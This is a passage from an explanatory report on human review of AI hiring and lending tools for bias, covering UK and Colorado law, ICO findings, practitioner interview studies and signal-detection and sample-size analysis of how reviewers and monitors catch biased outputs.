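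Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The article doesn't define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the government make regulations that classify particular kinds of case as having, or lacking, meaningful involvement.

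In the hiring example, one process could contain both kinds of decision. Suppose the recruiter studies only the 255 applications the tool recommends, and the tool rejects the other 745 without anyone reading them. A person is meaningfully involved in the decisions on the 255, but the 745 rejections are automated decisions if losing the chance of an interview is significant enough. The capable applicants the tool missed are all among the 745, so the law's special protection would at least cover them.

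However, Article 22C protects people after such a decision by requiring the organisation to tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer can therefore let the tool reject people and provide a human reviewer only for those who object. The UK change reduces the need for review before a decision and relies more on review on request.

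Article 22B keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about ethnic origin, religion or health. Sex, age and nationality are not in that category, so using gender and nationality as inputs, as the "generic" tool in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did, would not by itself trigger those limits.

*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance published by the information regulator (ICO) on 31 March 2026, uses the same two-part test of whether a decision lacks meaningful human involvement and whether it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO issued the draft for consultation. The final version will replace earlier guidance, and the ICO intends it to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation of the law, and courts can depart from it. UK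 courts may also consider the Schufa judgment but need not follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado has replaced its 2024 act on AI bias, which never took effect, with a law that leaves out most of its provisions. The 2024 act "created consumer protections from algorithmic discrimination", according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General's official page on the new rules. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it omits the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

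Those were the duties most likely to make an employer look for bias across all its decisions. The new act focuses on disclosure and on what happens after an unfavourable result, including human review. Discrimination is still illegal under the state's other laws, and the act divides liability for it between developers and deployers by fault, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Contracts written to shift this liability to the other party are void.

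The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a broader trigger than the GDPR, because having a human decision-maker does not by itself take a tool out of scope. The bill covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the main limit is that the output must "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

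The act also exempts tools that individuals use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A program that only shortens applications for the recruiter may therefore be exempt. This exemption seems too broad if the concern is bias, because a summary that leaves out relevant experience can harm an applicant as much as a low score.

### A score the decision-maker saw

"Material influence" would be hard to prove from outside, for the same reason that automation bias is. The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, therefore reverse the burden of proof, so the deployer has to show that an output did not materially influence the decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text as saying that an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies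 or recommends a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision.

The rules list the kinds of evidence that can rebut the presumption. The person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps.

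In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else.

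This rule is more concrete than anything in the AI Act or the UK articles. An employer can keep interview notes and work samples, and an investigator can ask for them. Three minutes per application may or may not be "reasonably necessary" time, but the employer at least has to defend the figure. The investigator would still be examining the conditions of the review, much as Laux and Ruschemeier's expert would, so an employer could have good records for a manager who read everything and still deferred to the score.

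An employer that rebuts the presumption also no longer owes the rejected applicant an explanation or human review under the act, because the act then doesn't cover the decision. That is sensible if the manager's judgement was sound, but if the manager shared the tool's bias, the applicant loses a review that might have revealed it.

Business groups opposed the presumption during drafting. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the Attorney General to narrow it to match the statute, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The objection has some merit, since "seen by the decision-maker" is a much easier test to meet than "affected the outcome". But without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, even though the employer holds nearly all the evidence about how it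 reached the decision.

### Review after a rejection in Colorado

If the act covers the tool, the employer must meet several deadlines after a rejection, which Staney takes from the adopted rules. It must explain the tool's role within 30 days and answer any request for more information within 15 days. If the applicant asks for a human to review the decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in the review.

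That ban removes one source of automation bias, at least if the reviewer doesn't see the original score. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from August, that called for an independent, trained reviewer with authority over the result and limited the duty to what was commercially reasonable.

Applicants can also ask how to correct inaccurate personal data behind the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but only the human review can deal with a score that is low because the model learned from biased ratings.

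Timing limits what the review can achieve in hiring. The answer can come as late as 75 days after the rejection, even if the applicant asks for a review on the day the explanation arrives. Someone else may well have the job by then. A lender or a benefits agency can reverse a refusal more easily, since approving one person rarely means removing another.

The effect of review on request also depends on who asks for it. In the version of the hiring example where each group has 200 capable applicants, the tool wrongly rejects 80 in group A and 125 in group B. Suppose one in five of these people asks for a review and the reviewer gets every case right. Then 16 more applicants from group A and 25 more from group B get through, and the selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78. If only one in ten in group B asks, perhaps because fewer of them know about the right, the ratio rises only to about 0.71.

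None of this is enforceable yet. As of early December the adopted rules were not final, according to Staney. A federal court order has also suspended enforcement since April, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state and the US government joined the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) predates the replacement act but also covers successor legislation. Under the terms quoted by the law firm Proskauer, xAI will ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules, and the state may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, xAI has until 17 December to file. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state cannot penalize or investigate violations that occur up to the end of the 14 days.

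Enforcement may be light even after that. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and businesses get 60 days to fix a violation. His office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw complains that this phrase is undefined and does not bind the office. That is also a problem for applicants who want to know when the state will act for them.

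### What the rules leave open about finding bias

All three jurisdictions regulate some aspect of the reviewer's position, such as authority, training or time, but none specifies how the reviewer should find a biased output. Their oversight rules don't specify whether to measure bias by selection ratios, error rates or swapped applications. They also set no minimum share of biased outputs that a reviewer should catch, and don't require that the person reading individual cases also see the totals for each group.

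The AI Act comes closest to supplying the missing information. It requires providers to examine their training data for possible biases and to state in the technical documentation how accurate the system is for specific groups. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that overseers should compare the system's performance with what the provider led them to expect. This comparison would reveal a tool that has become worse since its release, but it would not flag one that was always less accurate for group B if the provider had documented the difference.

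California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Under the three-part definition of human involvement that Zweifel-Keegan describes, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must generally offer people an opt-out or a human appeal. But an employer need not do so if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. This exception at least makes the tool's effect on different groups part of the legal question.

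In Colorado, by contrast, an employer's evidence of careful review can improve while the disparity grows. Suppose the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications in full, with plenty of time and complete authority, and disagrees with the tool 20 times, rejecting ten people from group B whom it recommended and adding ten from group A whom it rejected. Group A now has 160 recommendations and group B has 95, so the selection ratio has fallen from 0.70 to 0.59. Each of the 20 disagreements is a decision inconsistent with the output, so each helps the employer rebut the presumption. The state's discrimination laws would still apply to the result, but someone would first have to add up the decisions by group, and the rules on human review do not require anyone to do so.

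## What practitioners do not know about putting supervision into practice

The laws on human review leave organisations to work out how a reviewer should find a biased output. Many developers, deployers and reviewers favour a human check, but in interviews they also express a good deal of uncertainty about how to carry one out.

### What businesses say about their own checks

Most UK businesses that use AI say they check what it produces. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that 84% check outputs, 67% check them significantly, and only 2% have no oversight. The ICO took these figures from *AI Adoption Research*, a government survey. Technopolis Group, which ran the survey with another firm, says it covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, with 100 longer interviews.

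Only the 700 businesses that already used AI answered the question about checking. The 84% combines the 67% who reported "significant" checking with the 17% who reported "some", and another 10% reported "a little". If the sample was random, the 67% is accurate to within about four percentage points, so it is good evidence of what businesses say about themselves.

These answers are weak evidence that the checks work. Respondents decided for themselves what "significant" meant, and they reported how much they checked rather than how many errors they caught. The question also covered every use of AI. In the longer interviews, one very small firm described proofreading blog posts written by ChatGPT. Someone who knows the subject can see that a blog post is wrong, but a wrongful rejection of an applicant usually looks much like a correct one. The person who had used the tool usually did the checking,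 and only a few businesses had a set procedure. One small retailer wondered whether AI might be biased in hiring, then reasoned that a human would be involved, so "you hope it'd be picked up".

The answers also describe whole businesses rather than individual decisions, so a recruiter who spent two weeks on the 255 recommended applicants and rejected the rest unread could truthfully report significant checking.

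For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions in hiring. According to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

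The same chapter cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals automated rejections entirely. A vendor's survey deserves some caution, but 37% is far higher than the government survey's 2%. The difference is probably partly because the government survey counted blog posts as well as job rejections.

If employers misjudge their own processes, official statistics will be wrong too. The ICO's impact assessment reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data use automated decision-making, as do 10% of large ones. It attributes the low figure partly to the fact that many systems keep a human involved. If many of those people only glance at the low scores, the true share is higher.

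### How far the evidence goes

The ICO reports that "many" of the employers it spoke to relied on automated decisions, but it doesn't give a number. It was not conducting an audit, and the employers had volunteered to talk. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator are probably more confident in their practices than those who decline, so practices among employers in general may be worse.

The evidence on reviewers is much thinner. After its experiment on hiring and lending, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the HR and banking professionals who had taken part. It also held workshops with 14 researchers on fair AI and eight Commission policymakers, as Gaudeul and colleagues describe. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) chose not to count how many interviewees made each point in the full report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.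 One of their tables lists nine of the 13 as working in HR, but the codes attached to the quotations place nine in banking, so comparisons between the two professions are unreliable. In the experiment, participants' reports of relying on the AI did not predict whether they followed it, so the interviews are better evidence of what reviewers want than of what they do.

There are more studies of developers, but they are similar in kind. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 software practitioners across 23 countries. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Fairness*, interviewed 22, only three of whom came forward before being offered a gift voucher. The researchers accepted only people who had already dealt with a fairness problem at work, who probably know more about fairness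 than most developers. The review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) lists several older studies with 11 to 33 practitioners each. Samples like these can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

The developer studies are mostly about building and testing models. Boufaied and colleagues asked how practitioners define fairness, turn it into requirements, notice problems early, and implement and test a solution. They did not focus on what reviewers later do with the finished tool. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the use of AI inside companies. The researchers used their own networks to recruit 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, and interviewed them. Their roles included data analytics, security and customer support.

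Taken together, these sources leave eight practical questions open.

| Question | Who is unsure | Evidence that the uncertainty is real |
|---|---|---|
| What should a reviewer look for? | Reviewers | Thin: 13 interviews |
| Which definition of fairness applies? | Developers, researchers | Fairly strong: several interview studies agree |
| When should a reviewer override? | Reviewers | Thin: the same 13 interviews |
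| How long should a review take? | Deployers | Indirect signs only |
| Who has the authority to act on bias? | All three groups | Moderate: two small studies agree |
| What should the organisation record? | Deployers | Thin: one detailed case and some interviews |
| How can every candidate get the same review? | Deployers | Strongest: over 30 employers |
| How would anyone know that it works? | All three groups | Fairly strong: the same employers and several interview studies |

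### What should a reviewer look for?

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted more guidance on what to look for before overriding a recommendation. They seem to look for a good applicant rather than a biased output. The interviewers asked them to choose between two applicants while thinking aloud. One Italian banker said that knowing an applicant was a woman gave her little information, then assumed from the applicants' nationalities that the German had better pay and working conditions than the Italian. She used nationality to fill in a missing fact, much as a biased model does.

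Even practitioners who notice a bias do not always object to it. When asked to reflect on the tool's decision, a German finance professional called it understandable from a statistical point of view, including its use of nationality and gender. He compared this to pointing cautious investors towards countries with top credit ratings.

Employers have to decide how much a reviewer should see. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, some had set up their tools so that hiring managers saw only relevant information, which reduces the risk that managers bring in their own bias. Most of the tools included an optional question on demographics, and employers used the answers only for monitoring. But a manager who can't see which group an applicant belongs to can't tell whether low scores fall mainly on one group. At the ICO's roundtable, trade unions and civil society organisations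 argued that employers should make monitoring of aggregated data standard practice rather than focus on whether specific people had been treated fairly. Someone other than the hiring manager would then look for group bias, which leaves open what the hiring manager should check for.

### Which definition of fairness should they use?

Developers disagree about what fairness means before a reviewer sees the tool. Some of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed at first confused fairness with accuracy, which can differ. In the version of the hiring example where group B has 110 capable applicants, the tool correctly judges 83% of group B and 78% of group A, yet it recommends group B less often. Participants also complained that definitions were unclear and that they had little help choosing a metric.

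Written requirements don't necessarily help. Boufaied and colleagues quote one from earlier research that requires a loan system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider an applicant's finances, so a developer can't tell what the requirement forbids.

McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026). Practitioners described their organisations' fairness frameworks as fragmented and often disconnected from actual design work, with individual teams or companies setting their own definitions. Eleven saw a lack of AI-specific standards, and five were confused about what the EU's AI Act would mean for them. Several hoped that common benchmarks such as those in the Act would bring consistency. They will probably be disappointed, since the Act's oversight rules do not specify a measure of bias.

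The 14 experts at the Joint Research Centre's workshop could not agree on a definition of fairness for algorithms and people either, according to Gaudeul and colleagues. Some questioned whether removing protected characteristics makes a system fair, which is how the Centre had built the "fair" tool in its own experiment. If experts can't agree, more training for reviewers is unlikely to produce an answer, so someone in the organisation has to choose a definition and tell the reviewers.

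In 2019 Holstein and colleagues interviewed machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 267 of them. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary of that study, academic research concentrated on correcting algorithms and on numerical measures, while practitioners worried more about collecting data and auditing systems with limited demographic information. The measures were hard to apply because they require data on who belongs to which group.

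A reviewer has to work with the developers' decisions, often without knowing what they were. For example, if the provider equalised error rates but the recruiter judges the tool by its selection ratio, the recruiter will try to correct a tool that is working as the provider intended.

### When should a reviewer override the tool?

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the interviewees were most willing to rely on AI for analysing data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to trust it with soft information that an applicant doesn't state outright. The interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging case by case, and accepted its support more readily for trivial decisions than for important ones.

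This amounts to a rule that practitioners should overrule the tool when they have information it lacks. The rule is reasonable and fits the idea that each person deserves individual consideration, but it isn't aimed at bias. An impression from an interview may help a good applicant from group B whom the tool overlooked, or it may only confirm a prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues themselves describe this part of the decision as a high-risk area for bias.

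Some of the distrust also rested on a misunderstanding. Interviewees believed that the tool weighed each characteristic separately, while a person considers how age, education and income interact. The models could take such interactions into account, but LIME, the software that explained each recommendation, replaces a complicated model with a simple approximation in which every characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged the mistake, and that people may be the ones who consider characteristics separately, because they tend to apply simple additive rules. A reviewer who overrides the tool because it seems to ignore interactions may be discarding some of its better recommendations.

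Employers and others at the ICO's roundtable also wanted clear guidance, in their case on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulator responded with draft guidance and examples. In one, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also draw on other material such as CVs. An employer can copy that procedure, but the recruiter can't learn from it which scores to distrust.

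### How long should a review take?

None of the reviewers' requests that Gaudeul and colleagues summarise is about time, and the ICO's expectations for employers include no minimum time. The available evidence is about the volume of work. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At three minutes each, one person would need 500 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read them all. Reading only the 1,000 highest scorers would take 50 hours, saving 450 hours because nobody would read the other applications.

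This is hard to avoid, because organisations usually adopt the tool to save time. In *AI Adoption Research*, 65% of the businesses that used AI or were considering it gave efficiency or productivity as a main reason, far more than gave any other. The ICO accepts that automated hiring will "necessarily and logically involve decreasing human involvement", but still wants a person to consider each candidate properly if the employer claims that people make the decisions. It found this conflict most noticeable in rejections, where a biased hiring tool also does most of its harm.

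Developers can also be short of time. Six of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed said that a lack of time or resources limited testing for bias, and Boufaied and colleagues found that developers often give fairness lower priority than deadlines, model performance and missing features. A rushed developer may rely on the reviewer to catch any bias that testing missed, without knowing that the reviewer has three minutes per case.

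### Who has the authority to act on bias?

Reviewers are often formally allowed to overrule a system. One German lender told Gaudeul and colleagues that staff could depart from a recommended risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and had a good justification.

The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to use that power against its guidelines. They would follow a company instruction even if they could see that a recommendation favoured people with certain characteristics. One asked whose perspective the AI was supposed to take, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination.

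A reviewer who defers to company policy in this way adds little protection when the employer's own preferences are the source of the bias. Such deference is not always bad, because the reviewer will follow a good policy too. An Italian interviewee, for example, described non-discrimination as more or less an obligation in recruitment.

Some people inside technology companies likewise told McCormack and colleagues that they had identified bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because managers had already dismissed their concerns. A senior data analyst explained that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts present senior leaders with different options for a model's inputs, and the leaders choose mainly by their financial targets. An analyst in that position knows about the bias and can measure it, but doesn't make the decision.

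Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Ten also said that they had to trust other companies' compliance without evidence, and three considered the provider accountable for the system. So a reviewer may defer to an employer who trusts the provider, while the provider's analysts wait for their own managers to decide. Both studies were small, but their participants were different kinds of people in different countries and showed much the same reluctance.

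### What should the organisation record?

An employer could at least count how often its reviewers overrule the tool, and in whose favour. The ICO describes an employer that didn't do this, whose tool assessed candidates by online chat and marked each of them green, amber or red. Officially the colours were only advice, and a red score did not rule out an interview. But the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates with red scores, so it can't show that a red score means anything other than rejection. The regulator also saw no evidence that the employer periodically checked all the tool's decisions for accuracy, fairness or bias.

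Rescued applicants are easy to count, but the count is harder to interpret. In the version of the hiring example with 200 capable people in each group, 205 of the 745 applicants whom the tool passed over are capable. A recruiter who rescued none of them was either not reading the applications or reading them no better than the tool. If the recruiter rescued 40, they clearly did more than accept the tool's decisions, but the total does not show whether those 40 were capable or which group they came from.

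Practitioners also do not know which decisions, if any, reviewers should have to explain. The German lender needed a justification to depart from the system but apparently none to agree with it, which makes agreeing easier. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to document and explain overrides so that someone can check them for bias, but overriding would still take more work than agreeing. Requiring a reason for every acceptance as well would remove that imbalance, but a recruiter with 1,000 results to review would soon paste in the same reason each time.

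Professionals told McCormack and colleagues that compliance work focused more on keeping documents than on their quality, and that bonuses often depended on obtaining certification. More paperwork therefore does not necessarily provide better evidence. Records of group membership may be incomplete. The ICO found that the demographic question was usually optional, so an employer's monitoring covers only the candidates who answered it.

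### How can every candidate get the same review?

The evidence is best here, because the ICO looked at how employers' hiring processes ran, not only at what people thought of them. In one of its case studies, a hiring manager could see each candidate's colour rating and full answers. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person made the final click.

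Managers with too much to read will naturally start at the top of the list, which carries the tool's disparity into the review. If the recruiter in the hiring example reads only the recommended applications, a person reads 30% of the applications from group A and 21% of those from group B. Applicants in group B are then less likely to be recommended and less likely to have a person notice a mistake.

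The ICO lets employers choose between properly involving a person in the decision about every candidate and providing the legal safeguards for automated decisions. With 10,000 applicants, the safeguards look much cheaper, so large employers may well stop pretending that a person reviews candidates before they are rejected. That would be more honest, but still no one would look at the low scorers who don't complain.

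Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, for example about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, and filter out applicants who give the wrong answer. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, since the system only enforces a fixed rule. This seems fine for the right to work. But requiring a qualification that the job doesn't really need could exclude far more of one group than another, and no reviewer would see the applicants it excluded.

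### How would anyone know that it works?

Employers differ widely in how thoroughly they check for bias. In its chapter on fairness, the ICO credits many of them with good practice, such as asking developers about bias tests, running trials before using a tool, and monitoring its outputs, in some cases with monthly bias reviews. In its *Key findings*, however, it reports that many employers had not fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, and it calls the few that regularly reviewed outcomes "outliers". Both accounts can be true if most of the good practice took place before or during the purchase of the tool, when tests leave out the hiring manager.

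Testing in technology companies is patchy too. Participants told McCormack and colleagues that bias testing was usually informal and depended on somebody's personal interest. Eight of the 15 said they lacked tools for assessing AI systems. Boufaied and colleagues found that developers validated fairness inconsistently across projects.

Reviewers mostly don't learn whether they were right. The professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and so could not judge the final decisions. In the workshops, people from finance raised this most, and one suggested testing the recommendations against past results. This would work better in lending than in hiring because lenders eventually learn whether a loan was repaid, though that may take years.

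Even then, the feedback is one-sided, because wrongful rejections stay hidden. If the recruiter's bias leads them to reject good applicants from group B whom the tool recommended, experience will not correct it. A reviewer could spend years learning from every result that comes back and grow more confident without becoming fairer.

The experts and policymakers in the Joint Research Centre's workshops wanted organisations to judge supervision by real outcomes, not only by whether they had followed the rules. Nobody has yet done this across UK employers. The ICO looked at how employers organised their hiring but not at the results, so it cannot say whether those with monthly bias reviews treat applicants more equally than those without.

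## What shows in one case and what shows only across many

A recruiter reviewing the file of a rejected applicant from group B sees an application, a score and the words "not recommended". To tell whether bias affected this result, the recruiter would need to know what the tool would have recommended if the same person had belonged to group A, and that isn't in the file. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but doesn't know how that official treats everyone else.

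Group membership also tends to correlate with other possible reasons for a rejection. If the applicant has a two-year gap in her employment history, the recruiter may find the low score reasonable, unaware that applicants from group A with the same gap got through.

If the software allows it, the recruiter could change the group on the form and run the application again, but this test would not reveal bias in a tool that has no input for group membership.

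Some bias exists only across many outputs. When each group has 200 capable applicants, the tool misses 45 more of them in group B than in the other group. Even someone who knew every applicant's ability could not list those 45 people, because 45 is only the difference between two totals.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognise faint signals, such as a quiet tone in noise. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of unfairness, for example because a strong application has a low score. Unfair outputs tend to give a stronger impression than fair ones, but some fair rejections look suspicious and some unfair ones look fine. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold.

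Signal detection theory separates how well the reviewer can tell unfair outputs from fair ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before objecting (the threshold). Psychologists call a leaning towards one answer "response bias", which is unrelated to bias between groups. Objecting to an unfair output is a hit, failing to object to one is a miss, and objecting to a fair output is a false alarm.

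Suppose 50 of the tool's 1,000 outputs are unfair, and the recruiter flags 60% of those and 10% of the other 950. The recruiter finds 30 unfair outputs, misses 20 and wrongly flags 95 fair ones. Only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24%, are right.

This recruiter does the job reasonably well and is six times as likely to flag an unfair output as a fair one. Most of the flags are still wrong because fair outputs outnumber unfair ones by 19 to 1. If 200 of 1,000 outputs were unfair, the same rates would produce 120 hits and 80 false alarms, so 60% of the flags would be right.

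The share of correct judgements is a poor measure of the recruiter's work. Our recruiter is right about 885 outputs (30 hits and 855 fair outputs left alone). A colleague who never flagged anything would be right about 950 but would miss every unfair output. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, warns that percentage correct mixes sensitivity with the threshold. A test that used only unfair outputs would be no better, because someone who objected to everything would get full marks.

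The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For our recruiter, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. A *d′* of zero would mean the recruiter flagged fair and unfair outputs at the same rate.

### Moving the threshold

Being more suspicious does not make a recruiter better at telling biased cases from unbiased ones. If that ability, measured by *d′*, stays at 1.53, a more suspicious recruiter will miss fewer biased cases but raise more false alarms.

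| Threshold | Unfair outputs found | Unfair outputs missed | Fair outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 35 | 19 | 44% |
| Original | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| Lenient | 42 | 8 | 285 | 13% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one catches 15 more unfair outputs but adds 76 false alarms, or about five for each extra unfair output caught. Moving from the original to the lenient threshold catches another 12 but adds 190 false alarms, or about 16 for each. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the original threshold is the best of the three. But false alarms take up the recruiter's time, while misses harm the applicants, so a busy recruiter has a reason to choose a stricter threshold than applicants would want.

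Higher sensitivity helps more. With a *d′* of 2.5 and the same 10% false-alarm rate, the recruiter would find 44 of the 50 unfair outputs, though only 32% of the flags would be right. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say people can miss the relevant cues because of poorly designed interfaces, too little time, or problems with attention, motivation or training.

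All these figures assume that someone can say which 50 outputs are unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness first. One recruiter may look for results that would change with the applicant's group, and another for rejected applicants who could do the job. They will flag different people, and each may count some of the other's hits as false alarms. Laux and Ruschemeier think the unbiased outcome may often be unknowable, and in those cases nobody can reliably count a reviewer's hits and misses.

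*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts reviewers to outputs they should check, and suggests that experienced users might learn to predict where the system will be unfair. The monitor also needs a standard for what counts as unfair. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether such a tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of unfairness.

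### How well people do with a clear standard

Jakob and colleagues gave people a standard and measured how well they applied it. To learn how a company awarded pay rises, the 247 participants in the first study predicted its decisions until they got 18 out of 20 right. The company's rule was that an employee deserved a rise if three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. The participants then heard there had been complaints about bias, and judged 256 close decisions, each shown with the employee's scores, name and photograph. In 64 of these, the company had broken its rule by denying a woman a rise she deserved or granting a man one he didn't.

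The average *d′* was 1.66, with a slight leaning towards answering "unbiased". These averages correspond to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and flagging about 16% of the just ones. Since 25% of the decisions were unjust, about 60% of the flags would be right. If only 5% were unjust, about 20% of the flags would be right at the same level of performance.

Recruiters would probably do worse, because employers rarely have a rule that settles who deserves an interview. The experiment's task was also easier because participants only had to notice that a decision broke the rule. They didn't have to establish that the employee's gender was the reason, which no single case could have shown them.

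Participants had a lower threshold for suspecting bias when the company denied a rise than when it granted one. The threshold was also lower when a woman lost out or a man benefited, which is the direction of bias most people expect. In a second study, the researchers reversed the bias for some participants, so that the company wronged men and favoured women. The effect of gender then almost disappeared but did not reverse.

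Participants also rated how often the company had denied deserved rises to each gender, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). When the company had denied them only to women, the average ratings were 3.54 for women and 2.31 for men. When it had denied them only to men, the averages were 3.14 for men and 2.71 for women, a much smaller difference for the same amount of bias. In a third study, the company treated women and men alike, but the ratings were still 3.29 for women and 2.94 for men. Participants had just looked at all 256 decisions, yet their estimates of the totals were skewed towards what they expected. A recruiter who has read every file may misjudge the overall pattern in the same way.

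Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes older experiments in which students received data on sex, performance and salary at an invented company with discrimination in all ten departments. Half of the students saw the data in a single large table, and the others saw it one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

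*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* also used a company with ten departments. People easily noticed unfairness when the better-qualified gender in a department earned less. They found it harder to notice when that gender did not earn less, for example if better-qualified women earned slightly more than the men but not as much more as their qualifications justified. Any one department can then look fair, so the reader has to compare several.

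### Counting the decisions

Pattern monitoring replaces these impressions with a count. Someone records each applicant's group, the tool's recommendation and the final decision, then compares the groups at regular intervals. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises. The overseers check only that the results stay within a set level of parity and do not analyse individual decisions.

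Recording both the recommendation and the final decision also shows whether the reviewer's changes narrowed or widened the gap.

A comparison needs enough people to distinguish a real gap from chance. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are really equal (5% significance). Setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it is real (80% power). For 30% and 21%,

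*n* = 2.802² × (0.21 + 0.1659) / 0.09² ≈ 364.3

so the analyst needs 365 people per group, or 730 altogether.

The employer in the example has 500 applicants per group, which is enough to detect the gap. But a recruiter who handles 50 applicants from each group would see about 15 recommendations in one group and 10 or 11 in the other, and a test on those numbers would detect the gap less than one time in five. Several recruiters could each use the same biased tool and have no good statistical reason to suspect it until someone combined their records.

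Smaller gaps require far more people. Detecting a gap between 30% and 24%, which is exactly at the four-fifths threshold, takes 856 people per group. Detecting one between 30% and 27% takes about 3,550 per group.

A significance test also has hits, misses and false alarms, but its sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so with four times as many people it can detect a gap about half the size. Having more files to read does not by itself make a recruiter better at judging any one of them.

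### Small groups and combined characteristics

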